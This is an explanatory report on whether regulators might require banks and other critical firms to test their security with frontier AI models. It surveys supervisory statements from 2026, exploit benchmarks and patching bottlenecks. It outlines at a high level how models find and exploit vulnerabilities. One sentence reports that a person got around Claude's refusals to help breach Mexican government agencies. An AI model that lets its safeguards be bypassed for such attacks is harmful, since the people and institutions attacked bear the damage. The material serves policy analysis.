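# What would follow if regulators required critical firms to test their security with frontier AI

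## What would it mean to require critical firms to use frontier AI?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Since the spring of 2026, the best of them have been able to find and exploit software flaws with little human help. In frontier-model security testing, a firm runs such a model against its own code and systems to find flaws before an attacker does. A testing requirement would be a binding rule that critical firms do this. Critical firms, such as large banks, payment systems and power grid operators, are those whose failure would disrupt essential services.

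No regulator is publicly known to have required critical firms to use frontier AI. Since April 2026, financial authorities have urged banks to prepare for attackers who use frontier models. But Crisanto, Currat and Yong (2026) write in *When machines attack*, their survey of those authorities' responses, that firms "may not be required to adopt" the models for their own defence.

The argument for going further is mostly economic. A bank that finds a flaw in software that a hundred other banks also run pays for the whole search but gets only a small part of the benefit. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment?*, infer from this that firms may search too little. They also note that a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. They conclude that authorities should coordinate scanning and the sharing of results, a milder step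 than compulsion.

A testing requirement would apply to the critical firms that use frontier AI. It would place no new duties on the labs that develop the models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it would give them customers who have to buy. Rules on the labs themselves, such as licences or compulsory tests before release, are a separate subject. Crisanto and colleagues report that the US government's 2026 executive order on AI avoids mandatory licensing.

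### How a frontier model tests a system

The Financial Stability Board's *Cyber Lexicon* (2023), a vocabulary for financial authorities, defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a threat can exploit, and an exploit as a defined way to breach a system through a vulnerability. In practice, an exploit is often code that proves the flaw is usable. A patch is a software revision that closes the flaw. A zero-day vulnerability is one that no defender knows about yet, so no patch exists.

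*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model that prompted most of the regulators' concern. The team put a program and its source code in a container, an environment cut off from the internet and other machines, and asked the model in about a paragraph to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might lie, and ran the program to check, repeating this as often as necessary. At the end of each run, the model either reported no bug or wrote a bug report with a working exploit and the steps to reproduce it.

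To divide up the work on a large program, the team first had the model rank every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the most promising. A final copy read each report and judged whether the bug was real and important. Human specialists checked the most severe findings before anyone contacted the software's maintainers. About a thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

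Commercial tools follow much the same sequence. OpenAI's *Codex Security* starts by building a threat model, which describes where an attacker could enter, which data are sensitive and which parts of the code matter most. The customer's staff can edit this model. The tool then scans the code, tries to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated environment, and proposes a patch for a person to review, but never changes the code on its own.

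A model can also probe a running system from outside without the source code, as an intruder would. The UK's AI Security Institute tests this ability on simulated networks. Crisanto and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step intrusion into a simulated company in six out of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Regulated firms already pay people to do similar work, called penetration testing. Its strictest form, threat-led penetration testing, imitates the methods of real attackers against the firm's staff, processes and technology.

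Most of the work comes after a flaw is found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is an update on the scheme through which the company gave selected organisations the model. It covers 1,752 reports on open-source software that the model rated high or critical and reviewers then checked. About 91% were real flaws, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. According to the security company VulnCheck, only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer five months into the scheme. A bank fixing its own code should move faster than volunteers, and Anthropic reports that business customers did, but a rule that covered only testing would still leave out the slower part of the work.

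### How regulators make firms act

Each sector has its own authorities. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves mandatory cybersecurity standards for the power grid. Finance has by far the most extensive record on frontier AI, and its main authorities are prudential regulators, which work to keep financial firms safe and sound. In the United States, these include the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Federal Reserve. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks.

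Their instruments differ in legal force. Legislatures pass laws, such as the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs technology risk in finance. Regulators write binding rules under those laws, and also issue guidance explaining what they regard as good practice. The FDIC (2021) wrote into its regulations that guidance lacks the force of law. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Issue Final Rules Clarifying Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), the US agencies confirmed that they do not punish or criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance.

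A supervisory expectation sits between the two. It states what a regulator wants firms to do, and although it is not a legal rule, supervisors check whether firms have acted on it. In the United States, much of that checking happens in examinations, with an on-site visit every 12 months, or every 18 for eligible smaller banks. Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks* reports that regulators made more banks eligible for the longer cycle in September 2026. Examiners who find a problem can issue a "matter requiring attention", a finding that American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision* calls "nonbinding but influential". It is influential because the regulator can take formal action against an "unsafe or unsound practice".

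US regulators narrowed the definition of an "unsafe or unsound" practice this year. Under a joint OCC and FDIC rule, finalised on 27 August 2026 and effective 2 November, a practice qualifies only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and also has caused, or is likely to cause, material financial harm to the bank or poses a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund (Orrick, *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention*, 2026). The OCC (2026) tells examiners to put material financial risks ahead of policies, processes and documentation. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). A US examiner would therefore struggle to press a bank simply because it had not run a particular tool. The agencies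 would probably need an explicit rule to make frontier-model testing compulsory.

European supervisors have more room to act. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* notes that when they find material weaknesses in a bank's technology, the ECB can demand a remediation plan with milestones, deadlines and dedicated resources. It adds that neither this power nor DORA's provisions on intrusion tests give a bank the model it might need.

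### Four grades of requirement

A requirement to use frontier AI can mean very different things. The clauses below are invented, but the two milder ones stay close to documents that regulators issued in 2026.

| Grade | Sample clause | Position of a firm that uses no frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | "Firms should consider using frontier AI models to look for vulnerabilities." | Nothing happens. |
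| Supervised expectation | "Each firm will send its supervisor a plan for finding vulnerabilities at the pace of AI-enabled attackers, including any use of AI models. Supervisors will review progress." | It has to explain itself to its supervisor. |
| Demanding tool-neutral rule | "A firm shall find and repair, within ten days of any change, every vulnerability in its internet-facing systems that an attacker with the best available tools could find." | It breaks the rule unless it reaches the same result by other means. |
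| Named-model rule | "A firm shall test its critical systems each quarter with a model on the authority's approved list." | It breaks the rule. |

The UK provides a model for encouraging firms to use AI defences without requiring them. In May 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury said in a joint statement that firms "should consider adopting automated and AI-enabled defences". They wrote in a note at the end that they did not intend to introduce new expectations.

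The ECB went further in July. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter to the chief executives of the banks the ECB supervises directly, Buch (2026) asked for an action plan by 31 October and said supervisory teams would monitor its progress. The plan is therefore a supervisory expectation, but the use of AI to scan for vulnerabilities is much closer to encouragement, because the letter recommends such tools only "where appropriate", after a thorough assessment and under human oversight. A bank could satisfy the ECB with a strong plan that included no frontier model.

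A tool-neutral rule states the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the means. Whether this is less restrictive than a list of approved models depends on how many tools can achieve the result. Crisanto and colleagues reproduce scores from ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real-world vulnerabilities that measures how often a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, GPT-5.5 120 times, GPT-5.4 54 times, Claude Opus 4.6 15 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro 12 times. If a regulator had required a tester able to score at least 10, all five models, from three labs, would have qualified. A threshold of 50 would have left three models from two labs, and a threshold of 100 would have left two models. At 150, only Mythos Preview would have qualified. Anthropic then offered it only to organisations it had selected, so every bank would have needed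 Anthropic's permission to comply, even though the rule named no product.

These scores are from mid-2026, and stronger models have appeared since. ExploitGym also measures exploitation but not the search for unknown flaws, so a sensible regulator would not use it alone. But raising any performance standard reduces the number of suppliers that can meet it.

Letting firms use human testers instead would not necessarily give them more choice. The British authorities judge that current frontier models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and do so faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. If a rule measures a firm's defences against attackers who have such models, testers without them are unlikely to keep up. A bank would also find it easier to satisfy its examiner by running the best-known model than by showing that another method is as good. Some firms would probably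 buy the model for that reason, even if the rule left them a real alternative.

The two kinds of binding rule change differently over time. A tool-neutral rule with a fixed bar becomes easier to meet as rival models improve, and firms can switch as soon as a cheaper model clears the bar. Under a named-model rule, they have to wait for the regulator to amend the list. If a tool-neutral rule instead ties its bar to "the best available tools", the bar rises whenever a better model is released. A model that only matches last year's leader still falls short, so the tool-neutral rule can end up stricter than the list.

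### Dependence, concentration and bargaining power

Critics of reliance on a few technology companies often confuse three problems. Dependence means that a firm cannot do without its supplier, or could replace it only slowly and at great cost. Concentration means that many firms in a sector share the same supplier. Bargaining power is the supplier's ability to set the price and other terms.

Dependence, concentration and pricing power can occur separately. A bank may depend on the only contractor who understands its forty-year-old ledger software. That contractor can charge a great deal, but there is no concentration because no other bank uses them. If every bank in a sector tested with the same model but could switch to an equally good one within a week, none would depend on the lab, and the lab would have little power over the price. The concentration would still be dangerous, because a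 flaw that the model tends to miss would stay open at every bank at once. Banks also depend on electricity, and many share one network, but where a public authority sets the network's charges, the operator cannot freely set its price.

The technical setup for frontier-model testing suggests that firms need not become heavily dependent on one supplier. The procedure that Carlini and colleagues describe needs little more than a container and a paragraph of instructions, and a firm could point another model at the same container. Threat models, staff experience and links to the firm's code would make switching more awkward but not impossible. The greater constraint is finding a second model that is capable enough and whose maker will sell access. Testing also requires continuing access. OpenAI's tool, for example, pauses its scans when a customer's funding runs out. A firm that loses access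 keeps its old results but cannot check new code.

A requirement would most directly weaken banks' bargaining power with AI labs. Without one, a bank that dislikes a lab's price or contract can decline to buy and put up with weaker testing. If declining broke the rules, the lab could demand better terms for itself without improving its model. Competition between several qualifying labs would remove most of this advantage, but it would do less to reduce concentration if the banks all chose the same lab anyway.

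## Have any regulators required it yet?

As far as the public record shows, no financial authority had required firms to test their security with frontier models by early December 2026. Most had only encouraged it. The ECB supervised banks against an expectation, but that expectation covered their overall plans, not their choice of tools.

The broadest survey comes from the Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors. In a September paper for the institute, Crisanto and colleagues reviewed eleven jurisdictions and found that authorities were pressing firms to apply existing rules on cyber risk and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep essential services running through a disruption) faster and more thoroughly, rather than writing new rules for frontier AI. The authorities commented on the paper, so it is probably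 a fair account of what they meant.

A regulator can require a firm to prepare for attackers who use frontier models without requiring the firm to use one. Almost everything financial authorities published on this subject in 2026 is about preparing for such attackers. They wrote much less about firms using the models themselves, and in softer language.

### The first responses

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and US and British authorities met banks that month to discuss the threat. Meetings create no duties, but written statements soon followed. Crisanto and colleagues summarise what authorities in seven other jurisdictions did:

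| Jurisdiction and authority | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Australia: Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) and Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) | APRA warned in a letter of 30 April that models such as Mythos would make attacks likelier, faster and larger. ASIC called on firms on 8 May to strengthen basic security. In August the two published a checklist for boards. |
| Canada: Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions | Published two bulletins on AI risks. It expects boards to receive timely information on how faster attacks could affect defence and recovery. |
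| Germany: BaFin | Called for faster patching and created a division for short, targeted technology inspections. |
| Hong Kong: Monetary Authority | Told banks in a June circular to review their defences on the assumption that frontier models allow attacks at machine speed and scale. It is developing a resilience testing framework with the industry. |
| Japan: Financial Services Agency and Bank of Japan | Sent financial institutions a formal request concerning short-term measures. The finance minister called for faster patching. |
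| Singapore: Monetary Authority | Formed a task force with the banking association to share information and develop guidance. |
| South Africa: Reserve Bank | Set out expectations on cyber risk management, including continuous monitoring and the role of boards. |

No authority in these summaries tells firms to run a frontier model. The common request is for faster patching, which no model does for a bank on its own. Hong Kong's testing framework may matter more than its circular, but the framework's stated purpose is to improve banks' response and recovery after an attack, and a firm can rehearse recovery without searching its code for flaws.

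APRA's later advice helps explain the restraint. In June it encouraged organisations with early access to frontier models to share what they learned with their peers, which implies that most firms did not have the models. A regulator can hardly penalise a bank for failing to run software it cannot obtain. APRA also warned of sovereign access risk, the danger that a foreign government's decision cuts firms off from a supplier. That same month, a US export directive cut users off from Anthropic's newest models.

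US officials were, if anything, further from requiring such tests. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, told Congress in June that banks should keep the flexibility to adopt AI in ways that suit their own governance and business models. New York's Department of Financial Services issued guidance on extra measures for organisations to consider when the threat is unusually high, and cited the release of frontier models as an example.

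### The ECB's action plans

The ECB made the firmest demand. Buch's letter asked banks for action plans by 31 October, and its annex divides the subject into six focus areas. Each plan "should provide information on" all six, but the specific actions under each are only "for consideration". One area's heading includes "AI-enabled defensive capabilities", so a bank has to tell its supervisors something about AI in its defences, even if only that it uses none and why.

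The heading is stronger than the detail beneath it, where Buch suggests only closer monitoring of logs, network traffic and similar signs of intrusion. AI scanning for vulnerabilities comes under a different heading, patch management, and is still only encouraged. AI-enabled defence in general barely qualifies as a supervised expectation.

The ECB has been more direct in public statements. Crisanto and colleagues report that it asked banks to step up the search for vulnerabilities, even minor ones, with existing AI tools. This is the closest any authority in their survey came to asking for AI scanning outright. But those tools need not be frontier models, and a public statement carries less weight with a bank than a letter with a deadline.

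Buch promised that the ECB would compare all the plans, looking for trends and areas for improvement, and share its conclusions with the banks. The banks could learn more about the ECB's intentions from those conclusions than from the letter. If most large banks use frontier models and the ECB lists not using them as a weakness, the remaining banks will have good reason to think the ECB expects them to do the same.

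The ECB also postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to inspections case by case, so that banks could concentrate on the urgent areas. US regulators had already paused some of their cyber examinations in May. A compulsory testing programme would need the time of many of the specialists the ECB was trying to free.

### Britain's wording from May to November

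The British authorities returned to the subject several times, but their wording on the use of AI in defence did not become stronger than the "should consider" in May's joint statement. On 2 September the FCA published observations from a review of how frontier AI was affecting firms. Firms had seen improvements in finding and analysing security problems, but these improvements also depended on the harness, meaning the controls and processes around a model that make its output useful and safe. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) notes that the FCA introduced no new rules, guidance or expectations with these observations.

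On 19 November the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, published draft guidance on managing cyber risk. The consultation runs until 26 February 2027. *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that the regulators intend to clarify how existing rules apply to cyber security rather than add new ones. They expect the guidance to matter most to firms that both the PRA and the FCA regulate, such as banks, building societies and insurers, and also advised payment firms and investment exchanges to follow it.

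The regulators published a separate set of "effective practices" on AI the same day. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have* (2026) explains that these are non-binding and are not part of the regulators' formal expectations or the consultation. The practices encourage firms to look continuously for exploitable weaknesses, starting with internet-facing systems, and firms may use AI for this. But the regulators cautioned that advanced AI systems can give different results when repeating an assessment, so firms need to validate the results. They added that access to advanced AI "does not automatically create or enhance effective cyber defence".

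The wording changed from "should consider" in May to "may" in November. The difference is small, and the two texts cover slightly different uses of AI, but nothing in the change suggests a move towards compulsion. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said in November that "our response shouldn't always be more rules".

The same regulators left the tools optional even though they saw the threat as severe. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Seers (2026) reports in *UK finance sector cyber incidents hit second-highest level in five years* that the FCA received over 50% more reports of cyber incidents in October than at the previous peak, about 18 months earlier. The Bank wrote in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that advances in AI agents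 and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were making cyber risk a more prominent threat to financial stability. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, told the G20 governments that frontier AI was "the most immediate concern" for financial stability, according to CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets*.

Britain's testing exercises are changing faster than its wording. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) sets out three steps by the Bank:

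- It will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 stress test of cyber and operational resilience, which examines how firms respond to an incident and restore services.
- It planned an exercise for December on how financial authorities would coordinate during simultaneous incidents.
- It is updating CBEST, its framework for threat-led penetration testing, to reflect what attackers can now do.

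A firm can take part in the stress test without its own frontier model. CBEST testers, however, imitate real attackers, so if attackers use frontier models, a realistic test needs models of similar ability. Testers could then run a frontier model against a bank's live systems even though no rule mentions one. The Bank of England would have to decide how closely CBEST testers must match the best attackers, and that decision could bring compulsory frontier-model testing closer than any of the statements above.

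### Binding rules that already exist

Regulators write binding rules on cyber security. The FCA, for example, gave British financial firms 12 months to prepare for new requirements on reporting incidents and supplier arrangements, which take effect on 18 March 2027.

Some rules already require firms to test their security. New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial firms requires a penetration test at least once a year, as well as automated vulnerability scans, but it doesn't specify which scanner to use. The New York authorities could therefore take the position, without creating a new duty to test, that a scan no longer complies if it misses vulnerabilities that current attackers can find.

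Mandatory standards for the US power grid are much further from requiring frontier-AI testing. They require operators of important systems to assess vulnerabilities at least every 15 months, and a paper assessment can be enough. Operators of the most critical systems must also carry out an active assessment every three years, where technically feasible. Requiring such testing would change the kind of checking operators do, as well as the tools they use.

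The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, covers essential sectors including energy, telecoms and health. It does not mention any AI model, but it requires organisations to adopt security measures appropriate to their risks, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. This requirement could become stricter without an amendment. If testing with frontier models becomes normal practice, an authority could argue that it is part of the state of the art and that a large hospital group or network operator should be doing it. Each member state applies the directive through its own law and authorities, so one of them could have issued a stricter instruction in one of these sectors that attracted less attention than the bank regulators' statements.

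Britain has been preparing its own legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It had not yet become law in August, when Perez (2026) urged firms to start assessing it early (*What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill means in practice*).

The US government chose to assist firms. An executive order created Gold Eagle, a clearing house that coordinates the discovery, validation and patching of vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure. Crisanto and colleagues write that the order also gives eligible operators, including banks, wider access to the government's security tools. The clearing house addresses the economic argument for compulsion. If one organisation's finding reaches everyone who runs the same software, the total amount of searching matters more than whether each firm does its share. But coordination does not help protect software that a bank has written for itself,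 because no other organisation is likely to search it.

### How an expectation hardens without a new law

Even without legal force, a recommendation can become hard for a bank to refuse while its text stays the same. Several of the mechanisms that cause this were already visible in 2026.

In May the FCA and its partners wrote that firms "need to take action" against frontier AI risks in line with the operational resilience rules, which are binding. The advice to consider AI-enabled defences therefore reads as one way of meeting a duty that firms already have. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray described the FCA's broad principles as turning into "practical supervisory expectations". The draft guidance of November will strengthen the link between the advice and the rules once it is final, because its purpose is to explain what existing rules mean for cyber security.

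The trade press made the British authorities' statement sound even stricter. The authorities had written that firms "should" manage AI risks from their suppliers, but MPA's *Regulators warn financial firms over frontier AI cyber risks* said firms were "required" to. MPA was partly right, since firms do have binding duties concerning their suppliers. RegTech Analyst's *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules* called the statement "rules" in its headline, although the authorities had said otherwise.

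Authorities also borrow from one another and from industry. In June, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance co-chair, issued guidance on frontier AI. Crisanto and colleagues stress that it is voluntary. The group expected the time for fixing flaws to shrink from weeks to days and sometimes hours. According to Financial Institutions News (2026), its recommendations included moving from periodic assessment to continuous evaluation. A month later, Buch listed the guidance and the joint British statement in the references of her letter to the euro area's largest banks. British rules did not require those banks to read either document, but they now had a reason to, because the supervisor who would judge their plans had cited both.

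Supervisors then compare firms with one another. An examiner who has seen eight banks test their security with frontier models will ask the ninth why it doesn't, and that bank will need a better answer each year. The ECB will make the comparison systematic when it analyzes all the action plans. BaFin, the German regulator, can see more firms because its short inspections take far less time than a full review. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England set up a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum in July, where regulators meet the institutions that already have access to advanced models. Regulators who learn good practice from those institutions will probably come to see using the models as part of it.

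Buch warned that unresolved findings from earlier inspections "may become increasingly material" as the threat grows. A bank that did not fix a slow patching process in 2024 may face more pressure over it in 2027, even if the process is no slower.

Suppose attackers steal customer data through a flaw in a bank's own software, and investigators then find the flaw in an afternoon with a commercially available model. A British supervisor could ask whether the bank's board had considered AI-enabled defences, as the May statement advised. A board that had decided against them and recorded its reasons would have followed the advice, but one that had never discussed them would be in a much weaker position, even though no rule required it to buy anything.

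In the United States, most of the regulatory pressure to test would come after a breach. The OCC and FDIC's narrower definition of an "unsafe or unsound" practice depends mainly on whether the practice departs from generally accepted standards and whether it has caused, or is likely to cause, material harm. If most banks adopt frontier-model testing, it may become a generally accepted standard, and a serious breach may then count as the harm. A bank could decline to test for years without any formal criticism, then face enforcement within months of an attack.

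Courts can reach a similar result through negligence law. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tug owner liable for coal barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, which could have let their crews hear the weather warnings. No statute required radios, and most tug owners did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A bank's customers could make the same argument about testing with frontier models. That argument would be weaker if the bank could not have obtained the model, since any tug owner could have bought a radio.

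Two things slow the process. The US examination reforms leave supervisors less room to press for particular tools before any harm occurs. Regulators everywhere also adjust their demands to a firm's size and complexity, as Crisanto and colleagues found throughout their survey. Pressure will therefore build first on the largest banks, several of which already have the technology. JPMorgan Chase was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, so a supervisor could reasonably ask a bank of similar size what it had done to get equivalent access. A small building society could answer that no lab had offered it such a model and that it lacked the staff to deal with the findings, and in 2026 its supervisor would probably have accepted that.

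## How much security would compulsory testing buy?

Compulsory testing would probably add the most security at firms that can fix the flaws a model finds but have not started testing. It would add less at the largest banks, several of which already test, and could do little for firms that fail to fix the flaws they already know about. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the evidence from 2026 is mostly counts of flaws found and exploits built, not attacks prevented.

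### The argument for compulsion

If attackers will soon have models as good as the defenders', they could be the first to find the flaws in any firm that does not search its own systems. In June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this warning to mean that the agencies no longer expect to keep such abilities from attackers. Crisanto and colleagues cite an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones. At that pace, open-weight models as capable as April's Claude Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November.

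The lag gives defenders a short head start. If tests were required every quarter, a bank might first run a new model three months after its release. It would then have one to four months to repair any flaws that only the new model could find. Some attackers will not wait for open-weight models. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one person used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI to help breach nine Mexican government agencies, and found ways around Claude's refusals.

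Attacks are also becoming cheap. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that the computing for a full attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models, though these are less likely to succeed.

Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that some security specialists thought the reaction to the model was overblown. But Anthropic had then given the model only to selected organisations, so a quiet first month is weak evidence about what will happen once attackers have equivalent models.

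Attackers often don't need a new flaw. Crisanto and colleagues cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon showing that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US cyber security agency classed as critical in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The number of critical flaws reported worldwide rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day in the spring of 2026, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. Slow patching makes an early search more valuable, because a firm that finds its own flaw can start the repair before anyone else knows. It also means that many firms cannot keep up with the flaws other people have already found.

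A bank can see all these good reasons to test without a regulator's help, so the case for making it test rests on harm to others. The International Monetary Fund note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) argues that public intervention is necessary because a firm's incentive to protect itself may differ from what society needs. It cites recent technical failures in the euro area's and Britain's central payment systems, which disrupted core markets. A successful attack on a large bank could spread in a similar way.

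Suppose a testing programme costs a bank £2 million a year and cuts its annual chance of a serious breach from 3% to 2%. If a breach would cost the bank £150 million, the programme saves it £1.5 million a year on average, so the bank declines to run it. If a breach would also cost customers and other banks £100 million, the total saving is £2.5 million, and a requirement to test would leave society better off. But if testing cut the chance of a breach by only half a percentage point, the total saving would be £1.25 million and the requirement would waste money. So the case for a rule depends heavily on how well testing prevents breaches, even when the harm to others is large.

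Requiring each bank to run its own tests makes most sense for software the bank wrote itself. For shared software, one thorough scan with the results passed on quickly costs far less than a hundred separate scans.

It is less certain that banks would test too little if left alone. A bank bears much of the cost of its own breach, and JPMorgan Chase joined Project Glasswing though no rule required it. Testing can also push attacks elsewhere. If a criminal gives up on one bank and breaks into another, the second bank's loss offsets the first bank's gain, and the first may spend more on defence than the sector as a whole gets back.

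### What the models have found

The largest published counts come from Anthropic, which reported in May that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws with Mythos Preview, and that most partners had each found hundreds within a month. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

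None of these partners ran a controlled comparison. They received the new model along with up to $100 million in credits to run it, so they probably searched much harder than before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, covers 21 organisations that used the model. Their reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

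The widely used data-transfer tool curl comes closer to a fair test. Its maintainers had reportedly already scanned the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world. Mythos Preview should find more flaws in a bank's private code, which far fewer people have examined, though an older model might too.

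Bruce Schneier, a security expert, is more dismissive. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects that Anthropic has withheld the details. Anthropic says that publishing flaws before they are fixed would put users at risk. That is a sound reason, and outside security firms did check a sample of the open-source findings, but other researchers still can't repeat the search with a rival model and compare the results.

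Requiring a *frontier* model would therefore be harder to justify than requiring a thorough AI search. Anthropic's customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that any business could buy. A firm that has never used AI to examine its code may get much of the benefit from a model like that.

### From flaws to working exploits

The evidence of a jump is much stronger for exploitation. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 898 flaws in ordinary programs, the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript, and the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, a model received the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It had one attempt and two hours to build an exploit that gave it enough control to retrieve a secret. A second AI model checked that the exploit used the intended flaw and not an easier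 one nearby.

The main scores come from tests in which the researchers switched off standard protections, such as the random placement of programs in memory. When they switched the protections back on, Mythos Preview could still exploit 45 of the 157 flaws it had exploited before, GPT-5.5 21 of its 120, and Opus 4.6 none of its 15. Banks normally run their systems with such protections on, so 157 overstates the danger to them. The time limit, however, lowered the score, since Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits when the researchers let it continue for six hours.

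Later models have scored much higher. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a success rate of 42.4% on ExploitGym for that model, against about 30% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Mythos Preview's 157 successes amount to 17%, but Wang and colleagues used a stricter time limit, so better models don't explain the whole gap between that result and Astra's. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems in the company's own tests, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

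Scores depend heavily on the test conditions. Wang and colleagues measured a 13% success rate for GPT-5.5, while Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives about 26% for the same model. A regulator that set a minimum score would also have to fix the time limit, tools and instructions, or a supplier could reach the minimum by changing them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of that trend.

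A model's skill at exploiting flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. A model that can build an exploit can show that a suspected flaw is real and how much damage it could do, which saves specialists from investigating false alarms. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and ranking real flaws better. For a bank whose specialists are already overworked, this could matter more than a longer list of findings.

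### The patching bottleneck

A hypothetical bank's engineers can repair 200 serious flaws a quarter. Its old scanner finds 150, and they repair them all. A frontier model finds 600. The engineers repair the worst 200 and carry 400 into the next quarter, when the model finds more. The model improves the bank's security because the engineers repair 50 more flaws and can choose the most dangerous ones. But running it twice as often would add very little, while hiring more engineers would help at once.

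Firms described much the same problem to the FCA for its September review. They could find weaknesses faster than they could assess and repair them, and even after specialists rejected many of the findings, the real flaws put heavy pressure on engineering teams. Firms also reported that the harness around a model mattered more than the model itself. The FCA concluded that "organisational readiness is the primary challenge". The review relies on firms' accounts rather than measurements, but firms that have paid for an expensive model have little reason to play down its importance.

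A bad patch can stop payments just as an attack can, so banks test patches before installing them. A rule that produced hundreds of urgent findings could push firms to install changes with less checking. The FCA told firms to consider how to speed up repairs without making their systems unstable.

Open-source projects provide the best figures on repair. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or about 14%. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 1,596 reports of all severities across 281 projects, of which maintainers had patched 97, or 6%. Maintainers seem to have repaired the dangerous flaws first. Most of the reports were still within the usual 90 days that developers get before details become public, so the eventual repair rate will be higher than these early figures. The 1,596 reports covered only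 about 7% of the 23,019 suspected flaws that the model had found in open-source code.

AI may ease the bottleneck, since models can also write patches. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the number of repairs will stay high or fall as developers clear the old bugs. If it falls, a testing requirement would provide most of its security benefit in the first year or two, when firms search old code for the first time. After that, the main benefit would come from checking new code and rerunning the search whenever a much better model appeared.

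A long list of unrepaired flaws also creates new dangers for the bank. Attackers who steal it would learn where the bank is weak and might also get working exploits. A supervisor could use it as written proof of what the bank knew and failed to fix. A bank that must test but cannot repair quickly would therefore have good reason to keep its tests shallow.

### Why one clean result proves little

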